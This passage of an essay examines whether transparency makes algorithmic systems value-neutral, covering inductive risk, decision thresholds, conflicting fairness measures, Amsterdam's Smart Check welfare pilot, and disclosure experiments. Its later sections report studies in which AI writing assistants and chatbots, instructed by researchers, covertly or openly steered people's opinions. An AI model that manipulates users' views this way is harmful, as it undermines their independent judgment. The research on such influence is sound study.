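The county could avoid choosing between the two lists by asking for a number instead of a "yes" or "no". If a system reported that a defendant had a 30 per cent chance of facing a new charge, the county could decide for itself how high a chance should matter. In this version of the transparency claim, which is the most careful one, developers report what the evidence supports and how uncertain it is, and the people who act on the report supply the values. Philosophers have argued about the same division of labour between scientists and the public since the 1950s.

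### How strong is strong enough?

Rudner (1953) points out in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes *inductive risk*. Weighing this risk involves values because different mistakes harm different people.

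Rudner avoided the more familiar argument that scientists have values because they choose which problems to study. A critic can reply that the choice of a problem comes before the science begins. But Rudner thought that accepting and rejecting hypotheses was the scientist's job.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied this. He imagined a laboratory that tests a sample from a lot of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The laboratory can't tell from the hypothesis that the lot is safe whether a doctor will give it to children or a vet will give it to pet monkeys. Applying the doctor's standard would deny the vet vaccine that is good enough for monkeys, but applying the vet's standard would endanger children. If the laboratory reports only the probability that the lot is safe, it avoids this conflict because the doctor and the vet can each decide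 whether to use the vaccine.

### The judgment that does pass to the user

Jeffrey's proposal works well for AI systems that report probabilities. Suppose that a correct decision costs nothing, a false alarm costs 1 and a missed case costs 4. If the chance that a person is a true case is *p*, acting has an expected cost of 1 − *p* and doing nothing has an expected cost of 4*p*. Acting is better when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 0.2. In general:

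*threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)*

If the two errors are equally bad, the user should act when the probability is above 0.5. The figure of 0.2 makes sense without algebra. If five people each have a 20 per cent chance of being a true case, acting on all five will on average catch one and cause four false alarms, the most the user would accept for catching one true case.

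Likewise, the laboratory can report the chance that a lot of the vaccine contains live virus without knowing what its users care about. Suppose it reports a 1 per cent chance. A doctor who thinks that using a bad lot is 1,000 times worse than discarding a good one should discard any lot with a chance above about 0.1 per cent, including this one. A vet who thinks it only 20 times worse has a threshold of nearly 5 per cent and can use the lot.

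In Cato Unbound's *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil describes a group in California that was building a model to help decide which reports of possible child abuse warranted a visit from a caseworker. A needless visit can end with a child losing their family, and a missed case can leave a child with an abuser. O'Neil thinks somebody has to decide how many false positives they would accept to avoid one false negative, and that the data scientist should translate that decision into code rather than make it.

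Software has an advantage over human experts in leaving value judgments to the user. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, imagines a pedestrian who asks an expert in truck movements whether there is time to cross the road. The expert's "yes" combines an estimate of when the truck will arrive with a view of how bad it would be to get hit, and the expert may be unable to separate the two. When a model produces a probability, somebody else can set the threshold for a "yes". A developer who supplies only "yes" or "no" has set that threshold for every user, while disclosing the probabilities lets users set their own.

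### What the probability already contains

The developer chooses which outcome a probability refers to before the user sees it. The developer may also have built in a judgment about errors by making a missed case count for more than a false alarm during training, which changes the scores. If a missed case counts four times as much, a person whose real chance is 20 per cent will get a score of about 0.5. A user who doesn't know this, and who also thinks missed cases are four times as bad, will act on every score above 0.2, which corresponds to a real chance of about 6 per cent, because the same judgment has been applied twice.

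Disclosure fully solves this particular problem, because once the developer publishes the weighting, the user can convert the scores back. Most of the choices inside a model can't be reversed with simple arithmetic, though, and climate science has the best-documented example. In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker describes Winsberg's earlier argument about probabilities from comparing many climate models. Modellers have spent decades deciding which processes to add next and how to simplify them. Other reasonable decisions would have produced somewhat different projections, and so different probabilities. No scientist could work out how each decision should affect their confidence in a forecast, partly because other people made many of the decisions long ago and the decisions interact.

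Parker replies that modellers often make choices for practical reasons. They may add one process before another because they already have the code for it. This is a fair objection to the claim that social values must have motivated the choice. It is much weaker evidence that the choice is neutral, since a choice made for convenience can still be value-laden.

Parker's other objection is stronger. Scientists who report a rough range instead of a precise figure make their answer less sensitive to any single modelling choice. A forecast of 0.38 might have been 0.41 if the model had represented clouds differently, but the range "between a third and two thirds" would have stayed the same.

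### How much to hedge

Rudner had already considered the reply that scientists need only report probabilities. He answered that anyone who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey responded that scientists don't need to accept any hypotheses, including ones about probabilities, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view.

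Betz argues that scientists can avoid these value judgments by weakening a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. They can report a range, run several models, vary their assumptions and say what follows from each, or admit that they don't know. He wants the hedged claim to be as secure as the fact that coal burns, so that any remaining doubt is too slight to raise with a politician. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which instructs its authors to give a full probability distribution only when they know enough to justify one, and to say so when they understand a process poorly.

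Betz is right that some hedged claims are safe for all practical purposes. The developers of the Florida rule lists could truthfully tell a judge that their runs gave different answers about a 24-year-old with two convictions, which is more useful than either answer alone.

Hedging makes a claim safer but less useful. Suppose a loan officer rejects applicants with more than a 20 per cent chance of default. If the system gives a range of 10 to 15 per cent, the officer can approve the loan, but a range of 5 to 40 per cent falls on both sides of the cutoff and doesn't settle the decision. Developers can usually narrow a range by accepting a greater risk that the true value lies outside it. A range that is too narrow will lead the officer to make confident mistakes, while the officer may ignore one that is too wide and judge by the applicant's manner instead. Whoever sets the width is weighing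 these errors against each other, so inductive risk has moved from the prediction to the range around it.

Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientific advisers can't avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. For example, on the climate panel's scale, which Parker reproduces, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" means at least 90. An expert whose best estimate is between 87 and 93 per cent has to pick one of these phrases. "Likely" may encourage a government to delay building a sea wall, while "very likely" may encourage it to build one it doesn't need. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, also argues that the panel still has to translate its claims. Parker's point about rough categories holds for estimates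 well inside a category, but it doesn't help with those near a boundary.

Most philosophers of science think the ideal of value-free science is untenable. Brown, who agrees, describes this as a near consensus. Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) still defend the ideal as a goal for a whole community of researchers, who control errors over the long run. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a middle position that seems about right, arguing that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where methodological choices add little uncertainty about the probabilities themselves and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate those probabilities. A model that predicts which hospital patients will miss tomorrow's appointment could come close, because the hospital can compare thousands of predictions with the outcomes within weeks. Climate forecasts for 2090 do not meet these conditions, and neither do many systems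 whose users never learn what happened to the people they turned away.

### Three limits on full disclosure

Even a developer who wanted to follow Betz's advice to the letter would have trouble with each of Nyrup's three requirements for transparency.

The number of possible design choices limits what a developer can disclose. A developer who made only twenty decisions, each with two reasonable options, could have built 1,048,576 different systems. Nobody will train all of them, and no loan officer would read the results. Someone has to select which alternatives to test and report, and may leave out the one a borrower cares about most.

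Accurate descriptions of uncertainty are often technical, which makes them hard to understand. Betz himself mentions imprecise probabilities and fuzzy logic. More people will understand a simpler description, but whoever simplifies it has to decide which details to drop.

Some judgments are hard to make explicit because they rely on expertise that, like many of Feenberg's technical codes, is tacit. An experienced data scientist may discard a batch of records because it "looks wrong", and any rule they write down afterwards may not be the one they followed.

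Software that explains individual predictions has similar limits. Many of these tools vary the inputs to see which ones change the result, much as Betz recommends, but they test only a small fraction of the possibilities. They can still be valuable. One system for classifying skin lesions learned that malignant lesions were more likely to appear beside a ruler in its training photographs. A tool that highlighted the ruler would alert any doctor to the problem, since doctors already know that rulers have nothing to do with whether a lesion is malignant. But people often use machine learning to find patterns that nobody knew about. When a tool highlights one of those, the doctor learns what the system relied on, but not whether it was a good reason.

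### When the fairness measures conflict

So far the user has needed to choose only a threshold. A user who also wants to treat two groups fairly must make another choice, even if the system reports its probabilities truthfully and the user understands them completely.

Suppose a model screens two groups of 1,000 people each. Group A has 500 true cases and Group B has 200. In both groups, the model finds 80 per cent of the true cases (its *sensitivity*), and 80 per cent of the people it flags are true cases (its *precision*).

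| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Other people flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| People who are not true cases | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people who are not true cases but get flagged anyway. An innocent person in Group A is four times as likely to suffer this as an innocent person in Group B. No bug or prejudice is needed to produce the gap. It follows from a formula that holds for any group:

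*false positive rate = (true cases ÷ other people) × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × sensitivity*

The last two terms are the same for both groups because precision and sensitivity are the same. The first term is 1 in Group A and 0.25 in Group B. When precision and sensitivity are equal, groups with different shares of true cases must have different false positive rates, unless the model makes no false alarms or identifies no true cases.

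The user can equalise the false positive rates by giving up something else. One way is to flag another 120 innocent people in Group B, which raises the rate there to 20 per cent, lowers precision to 50 per cent and helps nobody in Group A. Another is to flag far fewer people in Group A, say 100 true cases and 25 others. The false positive rate there falls to 5 per cent and precision stays at 80 per cent, but the model now misses 400 of the 500 true cases. Many people in Group A will welcome this if a flag leads to a fraud investigation, but they will be angry if it leads to treatment for a disease.

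Disclosure can give the user all of this information, and it may reveal that the figures of 500 and 200 come from biased records, but it can't resolve the conflict between the measures. Better predictions would reduce that conflict, and a perfect model would end it. Until then, somebody has to decide which inequality is least bad.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to make this decision openly. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a system to flag welfare applications for investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, drawing on a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city had good reason to be careful, because nearly 35,000 parents had been wrongly accused of fraud in a national scandal over childcare benefits in which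 an algorithm played a part.

The developers chose a model type that people can inspect, and trained the model on 3,400 earlier investigations. The model used fifteen facts about each applicant, such as their assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, saving €2.4 million a year. It consulted its data protection officer, outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. When journalists asked for the code and documents, the city handed them over at once. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals.

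*Lighthouse Reports' Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the first version of the model on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants flagged by mistake | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
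| Share of flags that were mistaken | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Someone who looked only at the share of flags that were mistaken would conclude that the model was unfair to Dutch applicants, but any of the other measures would suggest the opposite. A needless investigation is a burden, because investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The city wanted to spread that burden evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants flagged by mistake.

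To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Among past cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and they did the reverse among the remaining cases. The two groups were then wrongly flagged at nearly the same rate. But the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were mistaken grew, and the model became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city hadn't thought to check for bias. Developers can sometimes improve a bad model on several measures at once, but they cannot mathematically achieve equality on all of them when the groups differ. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

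Amsterdam's tests of the corrected model had looked reassuring. In 2023 the city piloted it on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants faring worse than non-Dutch ones. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in *Cursor's Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred.

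Part of the trouble was that the scores could not be read as real probabilities. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, which looks like a slightly better than even chance that a case was worth investigating. But more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the actual welfare population. If 7 per cent was also the true rate, and the cases were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real chance of about 9 per cent. Under the threshold formula, that cut-off suits someone who thinks a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless investigation, which is nearly the opposite of what the city intended. This calculation is rough, but Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) point out more generally that nobody can set a threshold sensibly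 without knowing how common true cases are. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it is much less clear why the bias reversed.

The welfare recipients' council had objected to more than the threshold. Its members persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 they asked it to abandon the whole experiment, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city, as the system's user, could choose between fairness measures, but the people it was judging wanted it not to use the system at all.

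In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a system with so much bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Some staff wanted another year to improve the model, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uneasy about what stopping meant. Applications went back to the caseworkers. According to the city's analysis, they had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

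## Does knowing about a bias remove its effect?

Suppose Amsterdam had continued its pilot and told the caseworkers that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. A caseworker could then have given flagged women the benefit of the doubt. To cancel the bias, she would also have needed to know how much to adjust her judgment, and to make that adjustment in each case while looking at the model's score. The transparency argument depends on people being able to do this. According to its third step, informed users have made a tool's built-in choices their own, which is hard to believe if those choices still influence them in ways they don't want.

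Experiments can show how well people correct for a bias they know about. But a tool can also steer people who have made no mistake, and a simple game can show how.

### A game with nothing hidden

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Make Good People Do Bad Things*, describes a version of the value neutrality thesis in which an invention can make the world worse on balance only if people have "vicious" preferences that affect how they use it, or if decent people use it out of ignorance. A preference is vicious if it is fair to condemn someone simply for having it, such as a wish to see an innocent person hurt. Common failings like impatience don't count. This makes the thesis hard to refute. Morrow rejects it, but admits that even the Nazi gas chambers might count as neutral, because nobody would have built them without vicious preferences. The ignorance condition covers the drug thalidomide,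 whose users didn't know about its disastrous side effects.

Complete transparency would remove that ignorance. If Morrow's version of the thesis were true, a completely transparent tool could do harm on balance only through people with vicious preferences. Morrow argues that decent people can do harm with it too, because inventions change how much time, effort and money things take. Iris, for example, is a theatre lover who lives three hours from New York. A Broadway show takes up nine hours of her day and a local production only three, so she goes to the local one. When a fast train cuts the journey to an hour each way, she may switch to Broadway, even though her tastes are the same and nothing about the train is hidden from her.

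Iris is better off, but when many people respond to a lower cost at once, they can all end up worse off. Suppose ten people each decide whether to use a new tool. Each use gains the user 3 and costs every one of the ten, including the user, 0.5. If *k* of the other nine people use it, a person's result is:

*using the tool: 3 − 0.5 × (k + 1)*

*not using it: −0.5 × k*

The difference is 2.5 whatever *k* is, so each person does better by using the tool regardless of what the others do.

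| People using the tool | Result for each user | Result for each non-user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| 10 | −2 | – |

If five or fewer people use the tool, they are better off than before it was invented, but if seven or more use it, everybody is worse off. Once nine people use it, the tenth loses 4.5 by abstaining and only 2 by joining, so all ten use it and each loses 2.

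Even if everyone knows all this and has studied the design and the table, each person will still do better by using the tool. Better information can also increase the damage. Someone who wrongly believed that the tool would cost them another 4 in repairs would not use it, but would become the tenth user once the mistake was corrected.

Morrow's real example is fishing. Overfishing a large fishery is difficult with traditional methods but quite easy with industrial equipment. If one crew holds back while the others don't, it gives up its catch this year and the fish still aren't preserved for the next.

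Other cases in Morrow's paper involve only one person. People tend to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Watching television is pleasant right away, while learning a language can be frustrating or dull for a long time before it becomes rewarding. Someone may know that learning the language would do them more good in ten years and still watch television.

### Blaming the situation

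A defender of neutrality can reply that the situation is at fault. The ten people are in trouble because nobody can stop anyone from using the tool. Charging 3 for each use would stop all of them from using it, without changing its design. Knowledge would help, because people who have seen the table have a good reason to agree on a charge. According to an essay on Morrow from the IEET, a technology ethics institute, monitoring technology can make such agreements easier to enforce.

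All of this is true, but the tool is still one of the causes. The same ten people had no rule before the tool was invented either, and nobody lost anything. Its design matters too. If each use does *c* units of harm to everybody, using the tool benefits the individual whenever *c* is below 3, but universal use leaves people better off only if 10*c* is below 3, or *c* is below 0.3. Engineers who reduced the harm from 0.5 to 0.2 would turn everyone's loss of 2 into a gain of 1, with the same people, the same knowledge and still no rule. If they could reasonably have built either version, choosing between the two versions is value-laden in Nyrup's sense.

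Morrow considers a different objection, that the users are to blame because people who won't make a sacrifice for the common good may have vicious preferences. Morrow answers that morality can demand only so much, especially when one person's restraint achieves almost nothing. This answer fits the fishery better than the game. In the game, a person who abstains gives up 2.5 and spares the other nine a total loss of 4.5, so someone who cared about everyone equally would abstain. The IEET essay argues that a fisherman who understands how overfishing works and carries on anyway deserves some censure. Perhaps he does, but cheap industrial fishing could still have influenced him.

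Morrow's other, better answer is that limited selfishness is so widespread that it is part of the normal conditions in which any technology operates. Blaming it for the harm is like blaming people's susceptibility to poison for the harm done by a toxic insecticide.

Morrow's example of an online service that publishes political candidates' records and policies shows how two equally open designs can have different effects. If people need time or expertise to understand the service, well-funded interest groups will use it and the average voter won't. If it is easy to use, some ordinary voters will use it too. Both versions disclose the same facts about the candidates, and each could disclose everything about itself, but they give power to different people.

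### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

The players in the game reason correctly from true information. But a source often steers people because they trust it too much, and in those cases knowing about its bias ought to help. Policymakers count on this when advisers have something to gain. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure is part of virtually every policy on conflicts of interest.

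Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how well disclosing a conflict of interest works. In their experiment, which *Keeping a Clean Reputation* also describes, advisers gave other participants estimates of the value of a jar of coins. Those participants earned more for accurate guesses, while advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the guesses were high. Even when participants knew about the conflict, they did not discount the biased advice enough. Disclosure could also lead advisers to exaggerate more, partly because they felt morally licensed to and partly because they had a strategic reason to.

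A hypothetical example shows how this can leave an informed person worse off. Suppose the jar holds $20. If the adviser hides the conflict of interest and says $24, the guesser believes it and guesses $4 too high. If the adviser discloses the conflict and says $28, the guesser sensibly subtracts $3 and guesses $25, which is $5 too high.

The extra exaggeration occurs only if the adviser reacts to the disclosure. A trained model with fixed parameters won't react, although the firm that sells it might. Discounting the advice too little depends only on the listener, so it could occur just as easily with a model's advice.

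Even people who become suspicious of advice may follow it. A patient who learns that a surgeon profits from an operation may trust the recommendation less but feel more pressure to accept it, because refusing would look like an accusation.

### Announced defaults and visible models

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce, Hagmann and Rajpal, 2015) tested whether defaults still influence people who are told about them. Participants completed a hypothetical advance directive, a document that tells doctors which treatments a patient wants if they become too ill to say, with one option already selected. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their choices. The default continued to influence decisions in both cases, although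 critics often say that defaults work only because people don't notice them.

Nobody's life depended on the answers, so people may have put less effort into them than into a real directive. But the result makes sense, because even when a default is announced, accepting it still saves effort and some people may still take it as a recommendation.

A person can also understand exactly how a model works and still fail to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model, which used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Some people saw how the model combined its inputs, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output,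 but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large errors on unusual apartments, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

Later research on explanations had similar results. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which explaining an AI's recommendation did not by itself stop people from relying on it too much. Some explanations made people trust the system more. Explanations were more useful when people had to engage with them, had something to gain from a correct answer, or found it easier to check the explanation than to do the task themselves. An apartment buyer spending their own money might therefore have caught the error about the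 bathrooms.

### A warning beside a biased writing assistant

Sometimes an AI system influences people while they think they are expressing their own views. Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues published two experiments on this in March 2026, with more than 2,500 participants. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions from an AI that the researchers had instructed to favour one side. If someone typed "In my view", the AI might continue with an argument that the death penalty violates the US Constitution.

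Afterwards, people rated their position on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had seen the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who had not. According to Scientific American, this included people who used none of the suggested text. A suggestion can still influence people who reject it, because they have to read it first.

The researchers also tried a disclaimer like the ones that tell chatbot users to check important information, and people remained about as easy to influence. This is good evidence that such disclaimers don't work, but weaker evidence that transparency doesn't, because telling people that an assistant can make mistakes doesn't tell them which way it leans. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, so they probably saw nothing to correct. A harder test of transparency would have been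 to tell them that the researchers had instructed the assistant to oppose the death penalty.

### When the persuasion is open

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) came closer to that test in *Just the Facts*. They had American adults who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that argued against it. People rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after. Among the 333 people in the standard version, average confidence fell by 10.9 points. The researchers told another 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and their average confidence fell by 9.1 points.

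The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so it may have missed a modest effect of the announcement. But the announcement is very unlikely to have removed most of the persuasion. Presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference either. The evidence did matter, because confidence fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers instructed the AI to persuade people without facts or reasoned arguments.

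Even a well-informed user isn't necessarily immune to an AI's influence. A good argument remains good after its author admits to wanting to persuade, and ignoring it for that reason would be a mistake. A misleading argument can also remain persuasive if the listener can't find the flaw. Knowing an AI's aim gives people a reason to be careful, but they need knowledge of the subject to find out what the AI has left out.

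In one recent experiment, open persuasion changed people's attitudes about ten times as much as covert persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot. A third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's attitudes vary), while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

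The experiment does not show that openness made the chatbot more persuasive, because the two conditions differed in other ways. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, but the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, and many people may rarely have discussed economic policy with it. The covert chatbot also spread its arguments over eight weeks, while the open one concentrated them at the end. To isolate the effect of openness, researchers would need to give two groups the same conversation and tell only one of them its purpose, as Costello and colleagues did. Still, the experiment shows that an AI can steer people without hiding what it is doing. Velez and colleagues argue that users can avoid an openly persuasive chatbot, so experiments that assign people to talk to one probably overstate the danger to democracies.

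Telling people that they are dealing with an AI is a much smaller disclosure, and it can increase the AI's influence. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. They apparently saw little point in trying to persuade something whose opinions they considered fixed.

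Labels on written messages have had different results. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a survey experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans saw messages about public policies, labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert. Most people believed the labels, but the labels had no effect on how persuasive the messages were. In research described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI. A label may matter more in a conversation, where a person can decide whether to argue, but these studies differ in too many ways to establish that.

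### When disclosure does reduce an effect

People can correct for biased advice more easily if they have something to compare it with. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a later series of studies in which seeing biased and unbiased advice side by side helped people discount the biased advice properly. With two estimates of the jar's value, a person can see roughly how much the biased adviser has added. Outside a laboratory, someone has to supply the second estimate. Patients, for example, rarely get a second opinion on advice that might be biased, because it takes time and money and might offend their doctor.

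Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A person who knows that can ignore the advice. Most real advisers with a conflict of interest believe much of what they say, and some of it is right, so ignoring them completely would also be a mistake.

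Laws that publicise payments to doctors can also work by changing how doctors and drug companies behave. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research finding that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. It is less clear that the law removed a bias. Prescriptions fell for generic drugs as well as branded ones, whereas doctors who had merely stopped favouring expensive brands would probably have prescribed more generics. A federal disclosure law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay more to fewer doctors. In states that required public posting of payments, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

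For AI, the most encouraging result comes from Gao and colleagues. They asked 149 people, about half in India and half in the United States, to write short texts with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. Before writing, some saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, such as the importance it gave to family, work and religion. In this group, the AI's suggestions made up 24 per cent of the finished text, compared with 36 per cent in the group that saw no chart. The texts from the group that saw the chart before writing also resembled one another less, and more of them included personal stories.

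The chart clearly reduced reliance in only one of the three groups that saw it. The other two had answered questions about their own values beforehand, and one of them saw its answers next to the AI's. The researchers had expected this comparison to help most, but it showed no advantage. The main statistical test also treated each person's two texts as if different people had written them, so the result looks stronger than it is.

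It is also unclear what the participants were correcting for. The researchers made the chart by asking GPT-4o fifteen survey questions, and the same model wrote the suggestions. But they found that most of the suggestions were neutral towards the values on the chart, so participants who used less of the AI's text were mostly avoiding sentences that didn't express those values.

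## Language models with published values

The chart of an AI's values that Gao and colleagues showed participants resembles the disclosures that the United States government now accepts from companies that sell it language models. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which tells federal agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and they must be ideologically neutral. One failure the order cites is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers.

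### No slant, or a declared one

The first of the neutrality principle's two sentences requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate their answers in favour of ideological dogmas such as "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). The second forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". The principle therefore calls both a model without a slant and a model with a declared slant neutral, although the two are very different.

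The order also says that companies may comply by disclosing the model's specifications, its evaluations or its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins). In that passage the White House describes the neutrality principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments".

Suppose three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each offer the Department of Education a chatbot that argues for school vouchers when asked about them. Ash instructed its chatbot to do so and shows the instruction on the login page. Birch gave the same instruction but keeps it secret. Cedar gave no instruction, but its training data contained more articles for vouchers than against them. Under the order's second sentence, only Birch has clearly broken the rule, because Ash disclosed its judgment and Cedar never intended one. Yet a parent would get the same advice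 from all three chatbots. The first sentence might also rule out Ash and Cedar, but only if answers can be "manipulated" openly or by accident, which the order doesn't settle.

Ash's chatbot still embodies a value and favours a side. It probably also steers some parents, since people in the experiments on biased advice and announced persuasion could still be influenced after a warning. The disclosure affects who is answerable, because the department can't later claim that Ash deceived it, but answerability is only one of the four things "neutral" can mean.

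The order isn't neutral between the sides in American politics either. It lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that make up DEI in AI. Americans disagree about how much those concepts explain, so a developer who complied by training a model to avoid them would be taking a side.

### What companies have to disclose

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI, which is more even-handed but leaves companies to guess what counts as a dogma. Agencies must ask for at least four things:

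- the developer's policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that needs more, perhaps because the public will use the model, can ask for the system prompt, the types of output that filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government. One kind of bias test uses pairs of political prompts, such as one asking for a speech praising a tax cut and another asking for a speech praising a tax rise. Agencies should avoid demanding a model's parameters where feasible.

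An agency could receive everything on the minimum list and learn nothing about how the model answers questions on vouchers, since the test scores may concern mathematics or coding. The exception in the order is about what end users can see, but the documents go to the agency's buyers, and a caseworker using the model may never open them.

OMB doesn't require agencies to apply these rules to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but it still tells them to check such models against the two principles before using them. This check would be unnecessary if publishing everything about a model made it neutral.

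Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) explained the principles to its buyers in a May letter. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for many agencies, drafted a contract clause in March and revised it in June. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure that their models complied, while the June draft required them to ensure compliance.

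In the final version, which took effect on 19 October, the GSA removed the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and most references to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective when users ask for facts. They must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias in the model's output. The government may run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time.

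Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist whom Will quotes in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), thinks the changes reflect how unworkable the original requirement was. But the executive order remains in force, and contractors still have to supply documents about the principles on request. One day after the GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the order and OMB's guidance was mandatory. In *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper (2026) describes the templates the Pentagon gave its buyers for choosing which disclosures to demand.

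Testing a model's answers would treat Ash, Birch and Cedar alike, an advantage over asking for documents. But someone has to decide which answers count as ideological. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. She worries that officials might use it to reject companies whose models say things they dislike.

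### Getting closer to neutral

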